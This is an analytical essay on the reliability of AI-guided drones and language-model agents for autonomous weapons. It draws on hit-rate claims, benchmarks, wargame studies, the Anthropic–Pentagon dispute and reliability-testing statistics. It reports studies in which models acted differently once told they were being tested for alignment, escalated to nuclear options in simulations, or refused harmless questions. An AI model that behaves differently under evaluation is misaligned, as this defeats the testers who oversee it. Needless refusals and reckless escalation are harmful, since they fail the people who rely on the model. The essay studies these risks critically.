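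The earlier steps are becoming more automated, but it is hard to tell how far this has gone. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, wrote in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. In August 2026, Steckler found in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that drone autonomy still required "significant pilot involvement". According to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, one interceptor that shot down a Russian Shahed attack drone automated 95 per cent of the engagement, and the operator had to click only once.

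The Hornet, a loitering munition with a range of over 200 km, can detect, track and attack targets autonomously. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine fired that many in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. It is unclear whether a person approved each attack, and the source gave no hit rate.

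For FPV drones, CSIS puts the success rate at 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it. Other figures are similar:

- Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade had gone from 20 to 80 per cent with his products.
- The president of Shield AI, an American company, claims 75 per cent or more for munitions that use its software, in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*.
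- A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee drone, which DroneXL (2026) quotes, advertises over 70 per cent.
- The first ten launches in a test of The Fourth Law's module all hit, according to RBC-Ukraine, though ten launches are too few to establish a rate.

Most of these numbers come from people who sell the technology, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison in which the same pilots attack the same kinds of target with and without guidance. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

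The rate without guidance is also uncertain. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, reports that 43 per cent of his team's sorties hit their target, or between 20 and 30 per cent if he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference. In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official gave a range of 30 to 50 per cent for manually controlled drones, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. If the rate without guidance is 43 per cent, guidance less than doubles it, whereas the CSIS figures imply a roughly fivefold increase.

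Jajcay also found that enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 per cent of sorties. If guidance had kept all of those drones flying and they had all hit, his team's hit rate would have been 74 per cent, close to the figures for guided drones. This rough calculation suggests that much of the improvement comes from drones that keep flying after they lose radio contact. A commentary in Trench Art similarly argues that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem since Jajcay's tour. Neither point is evidence that the software chooses targets well.

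A "hit" also does not always mean that the drone disabled its target. Jajcay counted a hit when the drone reached the intended target, identified it correctly, struck it and exploded, but another weapon had already struck the vast majority of his team's targets. The operators CSIS interviewed describe a "reasonable impact radius" within which a drone will probably hit a tank, but perhaps not where the tank is vulnerable. According to a New York Times Magazine report in the AI Incident Database, an AI-guided Bumblebee hit a building that human pilots had missed, but it was unclear whether any soldiers were harmed.

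Official totals of successful strikes cannot give a hit rate without the number of launches. For example, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counts verified drone strikes since the start of 2026 in *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*. Units earn points for these strikes and can exchange the points for equipment.

More importantly, these hit rates mostly cover targets that a person had already chosen, so they leave out the buses and tractors that the software would have mistaken for targets if it had searched by itself. The war has produced much evidence about tracking and terminal guidance, but very little about the 2 per cent in the base-rate example.

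### Recognising an object and judging a situation

An attack can be unlawful even if the target is correctly identified. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. It also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. After a system correctly identifies a tank, the crew's status and the number of civilians nearby can change quickly.

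Current software does not seem close to making these judgements. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that it can tell a tank from a human "but not more than that", and that distinguishing a soldier from a civilian "has not been solved". Part of the problem is that Ukraine has gathered most of its training footage with cheap analogue cameras. Better cameras would help, but some relevant facts are not visible. A soldier lying still may be wounded, asleep or waiting in ambush, and the three can look identical from the air. CSIS reports that the thermal camera on one American reconnaissance drone helps operators see whether a vehicle has run recently. However, a tank with a cold engine may still have a crew inside.

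Testers can score object recognition objectively because they know which objects they placed on the range. They can do the same for some cues relevant to a person's status, such as a white flag, raised hands or the number of people within 50 metres. They can also stage surrenders with actors, but this tests only the kinds of surrender that the testers thought of.

Testers have no agreed correct answer for whether civilian harm would be excessive. Two trained officers may disagree about whether attacking a tank beside a clinic would cause excessive harm, without either making a measurable error. Testers could compare the software's judgments with the majority view of a panel of officers, but that would measure agreement rather than correctness.

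The commander can make these judgements before launch instead of leaving them to the munition. That may be enough for tanks in an empty desert, but not for a town, where the judgements can be out of date before the munition arrives.

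## Whether general-purpose AI models can be trusted with engagement decisions

A target classifier scores the objects in a picture, and a person decides in advance what the weapon may do based on those scores. General-purpose AI models such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude could take over part of that person's job. These are large language models, software trained on vast amounts of text (and now images) that can respond to instructions no programmer anticipated.

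A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and run it in a loop. Given an order, the agent plans steps and carries out the first, such as searching a database or pointing a drone's camera. It then checks the result and plans again until it has met the goal. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the example of a commander who thinks a hostage is in one of several trucks. An agent could search every camera feed for patches of blue that match the hostage's clothing and identify the most likely truck. Older military software could only raise alerts about conditions that someone had programmed beforehand.

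Suppose a commander tells such an agent to stop an armoured column before it reaches a bridge, and to stay clear of the village. The agent compares the scouts' reports with drone images, then chooses the search area, the launch time and the number of loitering munitions. Each munition may still use an ordinary classifier to find a tank in its camera images, so the classifier's errors remain and the agent adds its own. It might rely on an outdated report, or draw the search area around the wrong bridge. If the plan goes ahead without human approval, the agent and its munitions together form an autonomous weapon, and the agent has set the limits that a commander would otherwise have set.

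It is unclear how close armed forces are to this. Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system from the American company Anduril, has a language model at its centre. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Days later, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

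### The case from rapid progress

Many people expect more capable AI models to be more dependable, and models are becoming more capable very quickly. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures capability with a "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined this as the time humans typically take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, on mostly software tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

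Nobody would field a weapon that chose correctly half the time, but a long horizon at 50 per cent could imply high reliability on short tasks. If failures occur at a constant rate throughout a task, then for a task of length t and a horizon of T:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/T)

A model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes, and 99.9 per cent of the time on tasks of about 2 minutes. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold in a year, which would cut the failure rate on a short task to a tenth. On this view, models that an army finds too unreliable today will be reliable enough in a few years.

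The weak point is the assumption that success on software tasks carries over to other tasks. The formula predicts that a model with a 27-hour horizon would fail a one-minute task about once in 2,300 attempts. On simple questions that take people about a minute, many of them about pictures, the best models fail two to four times in 100. Researchers chose those questions because earlier models had failed them, so the comparison is harsh, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the formula does not apply to such tasks.

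Progress may also be uneven across tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models on enormous numbers of graded attempts. Identifying vehicles on an instrumented range is also easy to grade, so it might improve in the same way. Judgments about whether a tank's crew is surrendering, or whether civilian harm would be excessive, are much harder to grade and may improve more slowly.

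### Being right every time

The simple questions come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which Google researchers tested whether models consistently answer easy questions correctly. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that might change the objects or the layout. The researchers asked each model every question six times, then used the results to estimate how often it would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each question in a family four times.

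| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries | Right on all 16 tries, vision families only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |

The 16-try measure is strict. If a model answers three questions in a family correctly every time and the fourth correctly five times out of six, its score for that family drops from 1 to 1/3, because only a third of the ways to draw four of those six tries leave out the wrong answer. A weapon faces a similar standard, since a munition that assesses sixteen vehicles has to be right about all of them to avoid a false engagement.

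The pattern of errors matters as much as their number. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, a single-try accuracy of 97.8 per cent would mean answering correctly on all 16 tries about 70 per cent of the time. It scored 92.4 per cent because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Asking each question four times and accepting one correct answer as a success raises its accuracy only from 97.8 to 97.9 per cent. Repeating the question would therefore be a poor safeguard in a weapon, just as a second look is a poor safeguard against mistaking a tank-shaped tractor for a tank.

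Asking a different company's model may not help much. In one family of four similar questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, while the other three caused few failures. Success on one question is also weak evidence of success on similar ones. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had exactly one troublesome question, and Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question only weakly predicted failing similar ones. So an agent could pass a trial with a tank beside a barn and fail when the tank is on the barn's other side.

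Errors in reading pictures made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Partly hidden objects were a recurring cause, which is a problem for a system that has to find vehicles under trees. The 73 per cent figure is partly due to the test's make-up, because 58 per cent of the questions include an image. But more computation also helped less with vision. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic question families and by only 3 on vision families, so giving an agent longer to think might do little to improve how well it reads images.

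These results don't give an error rate for weapons. Most of the images are computer-generated, none of the tasks is military, and the models had no tools, whereas a military agent could use a specialised classifier. Selecting questions that earlier models had got wrong also makes the scores lower than they would be on everyday questions.

The test is good evidence that models are inconsistent, but it doesn't show that people are more consistent, because nobody tested people on repeats and variants. Individual people answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, which is lower than the best models' single-try accuracy, even though the researchers had removed the questions that fewer than three of four people could solve. If their errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would get 16 in a row right only about 21 per cent of the time.

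People who expect dependable control can also point to rapidly rising scores. Between versions 5.1 and 5.2, Claude Fable's score for succeeding on all 16 tries rose from 49.7 to 73.7 per cent, and its score on vision families doubled. But Kelly and colleagues cite Rabanser and others (2026), who found that on tests of agents, consistency and robustness to small changes have improved more slowly than accuracy. Consistency is still improving, so the disagreement is about whether it will reach the level a weapon needs, and for which tasks.

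### Guessing

A model can avoid some errors if it detects when it cannot answer reliably. A munition that cannot tell a tank from a tractor can keep searching, and an agent that cannot reconcile two reports can refer them to an officer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, tests a related ability using difficult factual questions. It takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The firm calls this share the "hallucination rate".

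Late-2026 models vary widely on this measure. The lowest rates were 4 per cent, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, while *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose two models with these rates each answer 79 of 100 questions correctly, which is the highest accuracy on the test. The model with the 4 per cent rate would give about one wrong answer and the other about twelve, but an officer who saw only the accuracy figures would think them equally good.

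The most consistent model in the Google test is thus among those that guess more readily, which makes it hard to rank models by reliability as a single quality. A low rate also does not require great ability. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 per cent. A model could even score zero by declining every question, so the rate means little without the accuracy.

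Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes guessing partly to the way developers grade models. If a test gives no marks for "I don't know" and takes none away for a wrong answer, a model that always guesses will score best. This seems fixable, and the Gemini results suggest that developers can get the rate very low. But these test questions are about facts and include no images. A model that declines to name an obscure treaty might still confidently call a blurred shape a tank, and there seems to be no public test of whether caution about facts carries over to images.

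Refusals can also be harmful in combat. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused harmless questions 1.6 per cent of the time. An agent that refuses at random may sometimes spare civilians, but it may also leave troops undefended.

### Wargames

An agent that manages a battle would also have to judge how much force to use, and such decisions rarely have an agreed correct answer. Researchers have therefore put language models in charge of imaginary countries and observed their choices. The best-known early study, by Rivera and others in 2024, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five showed statistically significant initial escalation. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most occasionally chose violent escalation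 or the use of nuclear weapons. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar results.

Those models are now obsolete, but the behavior of later ones has not been reassuring. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models led opposing states in simulated nuclear crises and chose from 30 options, ranging from proposing a ceasefire to destroying the enemy's capital. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain Payne's models. Under pressure, the models became less violent but never made concessions or withdrew.

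Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger study. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the share of responses that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM, though almost all of GLM's were threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

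For engagement decisions, the more telling result is that all five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, which may explain some of the disagreement, but that order should not affect a decision about going to war. A system that gives different answers to the same question is unpredictable for a commander, even if experienced officers could reasonably defend each answer. Developers can make a model give the same answer to the same prompt by always taking its most probable output, but a small change in the wording could still change the answer.

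Testing can change what a model does. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, given high or low values for five factors such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Each model's average fell. The models' apparent priorities also changed. The probability of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the added sentence, but civilian victims had the largest influence on 12 with it, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support.

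This is a problem for any army that relies on acceptance trials, because an agent might be more restrained on the range than in a war. A simple classifier may fail in a new place, but telling it about a test does not change how it processes a picture. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. No sensible tester would announce the purpose of a trial so bluntly, but models can sometimes recognise a test without being told, and a range with staged targets may be easy to recognise.

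All these studies are artificial. The models chose from fixed lists or gave a number, the decisions were about wars and nuclear threats rather than single attacks, and the models Jensen tested (which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) are older than the late-2026 frontier. The studies cannot show how often an agent would attack a bus, but they suggest that its choices could depend on details of the prompt that a commander would think irrelevant.

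### Who interprets the order

Davidovic argues that four features that make agents useful for combining reports and managing battles each move a decision from a person to the machine. Agents take the initiative, interpret unstructured information, break a goal into smaller goals, and remember what happened earlier. An agent that takes the initiative decides when its evidence is sufficient and when to consult a human, and one that breaks "maintain air superiority" into smaller goals decides, in effect, what the commander meant. Better test scores would not fully answer this objection.

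Davidovic's argument starts from international proposals on military AI, which require human judgement over the use of force but disagree about its form. At a minimum, Davidovic argues, a person's judgement should be a key part of the explanation of why a particular target was hit. One vehicle is often struck rather than another mainly because an analysis combined the reports and picked it out. If an agent did that analysis, human judgement no longer explains the outcome, so the minimum is not met. Davidovic concludes that using agents to combine data and manage battles in lethal settings cannot be justified now or in the foreseeable future, but allows that other military uses may be acceptable.

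Davidovic argues that the judgement people exercised when they built and tested the agent is too remote from the outcome to explain it, especially when the agent revises its plan as it goes. Davidovic also doubts that a human supervisor could follow so many steps in real time without a second AI to summarise them, and the supervisor would then have to trust the second AI's interpretation.

A harder case for Davidovic is that commanders already delegate interpretation to people. A general who orders a brigade to hold a valley does not choose its targets, and an intelligence officer's reading of the reports may explain a strike better than anything the general did. We do not usually conclude that the general has lost control. Davidovic could reply that the intelligence officer is a person whose judgement counts and whom a court can punish. That seems right if the purpose of human judgement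 is responsibility or dignity. The reply is weaker if the purpose is safety, because an AI agent that made fewer false engagements than the staff it replaced would be safer no matter who interpreted the reports.

Memory creates a more practical difficulty because it lets an agent change its behaviour after testing. In one of Davidovic's examples, an agent recalls that tree shade once changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, so it requires less confidence before proceeding the next time. This may be sensible, but the agent's threshold for attack is no longer the one that was tested. Testers would have to freeze or erase the memory to keep their results valid, which would make the agent less useful.

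### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Whether these models are dependable enough became the subject of a contract dispute in early 2026. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the language.

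Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and did not object to them in principle. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving reliability, and that the department had not accepted.

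The department maintained that it should have the models for all lawful purposes. According to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), the department's central point was that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days.

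The two sides were partly answering different questions. Amodei's claim is about engineering, but the statement includes no test results or threshold to support it. The claim also covers every fully autonomous weapon, so Wood's objection to blanket claims applies. The later measurements of consistency and vision fit Amodei's doubts, but they do not rule out a narrow use such as defending a ship against missiles. The department's argument, as reported, is about who decides. The department can say that elected governments are accountable for military decisions, and that its own directive already requires testing before it fields an autonomous weapon. Anthropic can reply that a developer knows its model's weaknesses best, and that a use can be formally lawful before anyone has shown that the model is good enough for it.

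The courts have split over the department's response. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two legal powers. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful, calling it retaliation for protected speech and "arbitrary and capricious" (Isenberg, 2026, *Anthropic Beat the Pentagon in Court*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny. As reported, neither ruling decides whether language models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

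On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

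## How many trials a reliability claim needs

In his statement, Amodei did not specify a failure rate at which a model would become reliable enough for a weapon. For any given rate, we can use probability theory to calculate the minimum number of trials needed to show that a weapon meets it. A test range could run enough trials to show a rate of one failure in 1,000, at least in a single set of conditions, but not nearly enough for the rates that airliners have to meet. In war, most trials are also weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

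### Trials without a failure

Let one trial be a sortie in which the loitering munition searches its square for 30 minutes, and let a failure be any false engagement during that sortie. If each sortie fails with probability p and the sorties are independent, the chance that n of them all go without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To show that the failure probability is below p, the army flies so many sorties that a munition with a failure probability of p would be unlikely to get through them all. At 95 per cent confidence, "unlikely" means a chance of 5 per cent or less:

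(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A claim of "less than one in 1,000" therefore takes about 3,000 sorties without a failure. The army can still make the claim after a failure or two, but it needs more sorties in total:

| Claimed failure probability | Sorties needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
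| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

Allowing one failure raises the number of sorties needed by 58 per cent, from 299 to 473. The army has to decide in advance how many failures it will allow, because extending a trial after a failure makes it easier for an unreliable munition to pass. If the army plans 299 sorties but extends the trial to 473 when one fails, a munition that fails once in 100 sorties on average has about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing, up from 5 per cent.

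Good munitions often fail this test. A munition that fails once in 200 sorties fails half as often as the one-in-100 claim allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 sorties without a failure. To have a 95 per cent chance, it would have to fail only about once in 5,800 sorties. Passing also does not make it 95 per cent certain that a munition is good. If 100 manufacturers each submit a munition that fails once in 100 sorties, about five will pass by luck.

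The smaller trial counts are practical. A trial munition needs no warhead, so it can fly again. A range that flies one munition at a time can complete 16 sorties in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 299 sorties would take under three weeks, 2,995 about six months and 29,956 just over five years. But each of these totals covers only one set of conditions. Testing the one-in-1,000 claim separately in each of the sixty combinations of terrain, weather and crew training described earlier would take 179,700 sorties, or about 31 years on the same range.

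The sorties must also include the situations the claim covers. If a civilian vehicle came into view in only 19 of the 299 sorties, the army has only 19 trials of whether the munition spares civilian vehicles. Nineteen successes support a claim that the failure rate is below 15 per cent, not below 1 per cent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found a related problem with self-driving cars. Records that count failures without separating false alarms from misses can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

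### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

The classic results on this subject concern much lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software whose failure could kill, such as an airliner's flight controls. The required probability of failure for such software is around one in 10 million to one in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours. They calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before its first failure. That is more than a million years of running one copy, or 114 years of running 10,000 copies at once.

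One of two shortcuts they also examined is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they cite, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after engineers had removed one bug, and on 0.08 per cent after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the airliner standard, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. Similarly, the rapid growth of AI time horizons may be a good reason to expect that a future model will be reliable, but it cannot replace trials of that model.

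The other shortcut is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But teams tend to make similar mistakes. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

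Testing may not reveal that software versions tend to fail together. Suppose, as Butler and Finelli do, that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably produce no joint failure. Engineers might then assume the failures are independent and estimate the joint rate at about one in 10 billion hours, which is a thousand times too low. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that AI agents built on the same model also tend to fail together, so engineers should not simply multiply their failure probabilities.

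Systems that rarely receive inputs are an exception, and weapons might be among them. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they could test it to the airliner standard in 16 days. A munition makes few decisions to attack, so fast simulated trials could in principle cover a great many such decisions, if the simulation were realistic enough.

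Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much a period of safe operation should change an assessor's confidence. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, recalls their conclusion that the limited flying airliners did before certification added almost nothing to confidence in an accident rate of one in a billion per hour. Almost all of the confidence had to come from other evidence, and they did not think that evidence made such claims plausible either.

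Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, brought the same reasoning to a much wider audience by applying the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require observing 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Injuries and crashes are more common, so a few million miles would be enough to test claims about those.

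The software engineer Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would take 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow large numbers of cars onto the roads, not whether a large fleet already there has proved safe.

The same distinction applies to weapons. One source said that Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, which is more sorties than most test programmes could fly. If investigators had checked every strike and found no false engagements, the record would support a claim that no more than about one in 3,300 strikes is a false engagement. But that evidence would have arrived after the decision to use the weapon, and nobody seems to have published such a check.

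### Adding evidence from before the trials

An army usually knows something about a weapon before its first sortie, and ignoring that knowledge seems wasteful. Bayesian inference starts with an assessor's beliefs about the failure rate and updates them with the trial results. But the assessor must assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people can justify that much detail, and when the trials produce no failures, the details may largely determine the result.

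Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor might state only that they are 90 per cent sure the failure probability is no higher than some ambitious goal, written ε. Many sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest confidence after the trials. If no trial fails, the worst case is a 90 per cent chance that the failure probability is exactly ε and a 10 per cent chance that it is just above the claimed limit p. With θ for the initial 90 per cent:

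Confidence after n successes = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this to Kalra and Paddock's example. An assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. An assessor who is only 10 per cent sure needs 476 million.

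For the munition, suppose the claim is one in 1,000 and the goal is one in 100,000. The number of failure-free sorties needed for 95 per cent confidence is then:

- 5,191 for an assessor who starts 10 per cent sure that the munition meets the goal
- 2,973 for one who starts 50 per cent sure
- 755 for one who starts 90 per cent sure.

An assessor who starts 95 per cent sure needs no trials. The method can therefore cut the ordinary total of 2,995 trials by three-quarters, but only by relying more on the earlier evidence.

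A failure then adds far more trials. If we also assume that no munition can fail less often than once in a million sorties, a single failure raises the 90 per cent assessor's total from 755 trials to roughly 7,700, compared with 4,742 in the ordinary test. The assessor believed the munition was probably so reliable that a failure would be very surprising, so a failure is strong evidence against that belief.

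It is hard to see what would justify starting at 90 per cent for a munition that recognises its own targets. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a self-driving car could come from simple safety systems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. A similarly simple, checkable system can keep a munition inside its square or end its search after thirty minutes, but it cannot tell a bus from a tank, because that is the problem the learned software is there to solve.

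### Assumptions that war breaks

All of these totals assume that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that nothing important changes afterwards.

Trials are often not independent, even on a test range. Suppose an army flies 3,000 sorties, 100 over each of 30 sites, and that whether the software makes a mistake depends entirely on the site. The army then has only 30 independent trials, which support a claim that the error rate is below 9.5 per cent, rather than below 0.1 per cent. In practice, the number of independent trials is probably somewhere between 30 and 3,000, but the army may not know where.

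Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the conservative method to assessors who think successive trials may be correlated. They found that more trials without a failure can eventually lower such an assessor's confidence, because a very long run of successes might mean that the tests were too easy or that the testers were missing failures. The exception is software simple enough that it might contain no faults, but even then confidence is limited. An assessor who starts 70 per cent sure that the software is faultless, but sees a 10 per cent chance that the trials are positively correlated, can never be more than about 87.5 per cent confident, however many trials succeed. This is a worst-case calculation, and an assessor who can defend more detailed beliefs may reach a higher figure.

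Good results in one place may not hold in another, as Shaya found with radar images. An enemy makes the problem worse, because p is an average over the situations the munition meets, and the enemy chooses many of them. Suppose that the munition mistakes a lorry for a tank only when a certain kind of tarpaulin covers the lorry, and that this happens in one sortie in 1,000. An enemy who discovers this could put such lorries in every square, to waste munitions or to provoke strikes on civilian drivers. The failure rate could then rise towards 100 per cent without any change in the software. Self-driving cars have to cope with rain and bad drivers, but seldom with people searching for their weaknesses.

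The army will respond by changing the software, which also weakens the evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that trials support a claim only about the version that flew in them. Ukrainian engineers retrain their models so often that a version could easily be replaced before a six-month trial of it ended.

Earlier trials may still count if there is good reason to think the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues worked this out for a car whose old version had driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new version is at least as safe, the car needs about 19 million more miles. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. Retraining a classifier on new enemy vehicles can change how it labels other vehicles, so even 80 per cent confidence may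 be too high for the munition.

Strigini accepts that the assumptions behind this calculation are normally false, but argues that the calculation is still useful for exposing overconfidence. If a manufacturer claims one failure in 10,000 sorties on the basis of 500 successful ones, the claim lacks support even if all the assumptions hold.

### Ten thousand sorties

The failure probability also doesn't show how failures are distributed. Suppose an army launches 100 munitions a day for 100 days, or 10,000 in total, and the average failure probability is one in 1,000. The expected number of false engagements is ten, but the outcome could differ greatly depending on what causes the failures.

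If each sortie fails independently, the total will usually be between 4 and 17. But failures may have a shared cause, a single fault that makes many copies of a system fail in the same way. For example, on one day in 1,000, a faulty map might make all of that day's 100 munitions attack the wrong targets. In one campaign in 1,000, a fault in the recognition software might affect every munition throughout the campaign.

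| Cause of the failures | Average number of false engagements | Chance of none | A bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 | More than 20, in about 1 campaign in 600 |
| A faulty map for one day | 10 | 90% | 100 or more, in about 1 campaign in 10 |
| A software fault in every munition | 10 | 99.9% | 10,000, in 1 campaign in 1,000 |

The last outcome is extreme, since commanders would presumably stop launching once they noticed the errors. But they might not notice for a day or two, especially if nobody can inspect the wreckage.

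Trials are also much worse at detecting errors with a shared cause than independent errors. In a trial of 3,000 sorties over 30 days, a munition with independent errors has about a 5 per cent chance of passing without a failure. One with the faulty-map problem has a 97 per cent chance, because a bad day is unlikely to fall within the trial. To detect the problem, the army would need to test on more days rather than fly more sorties per day.

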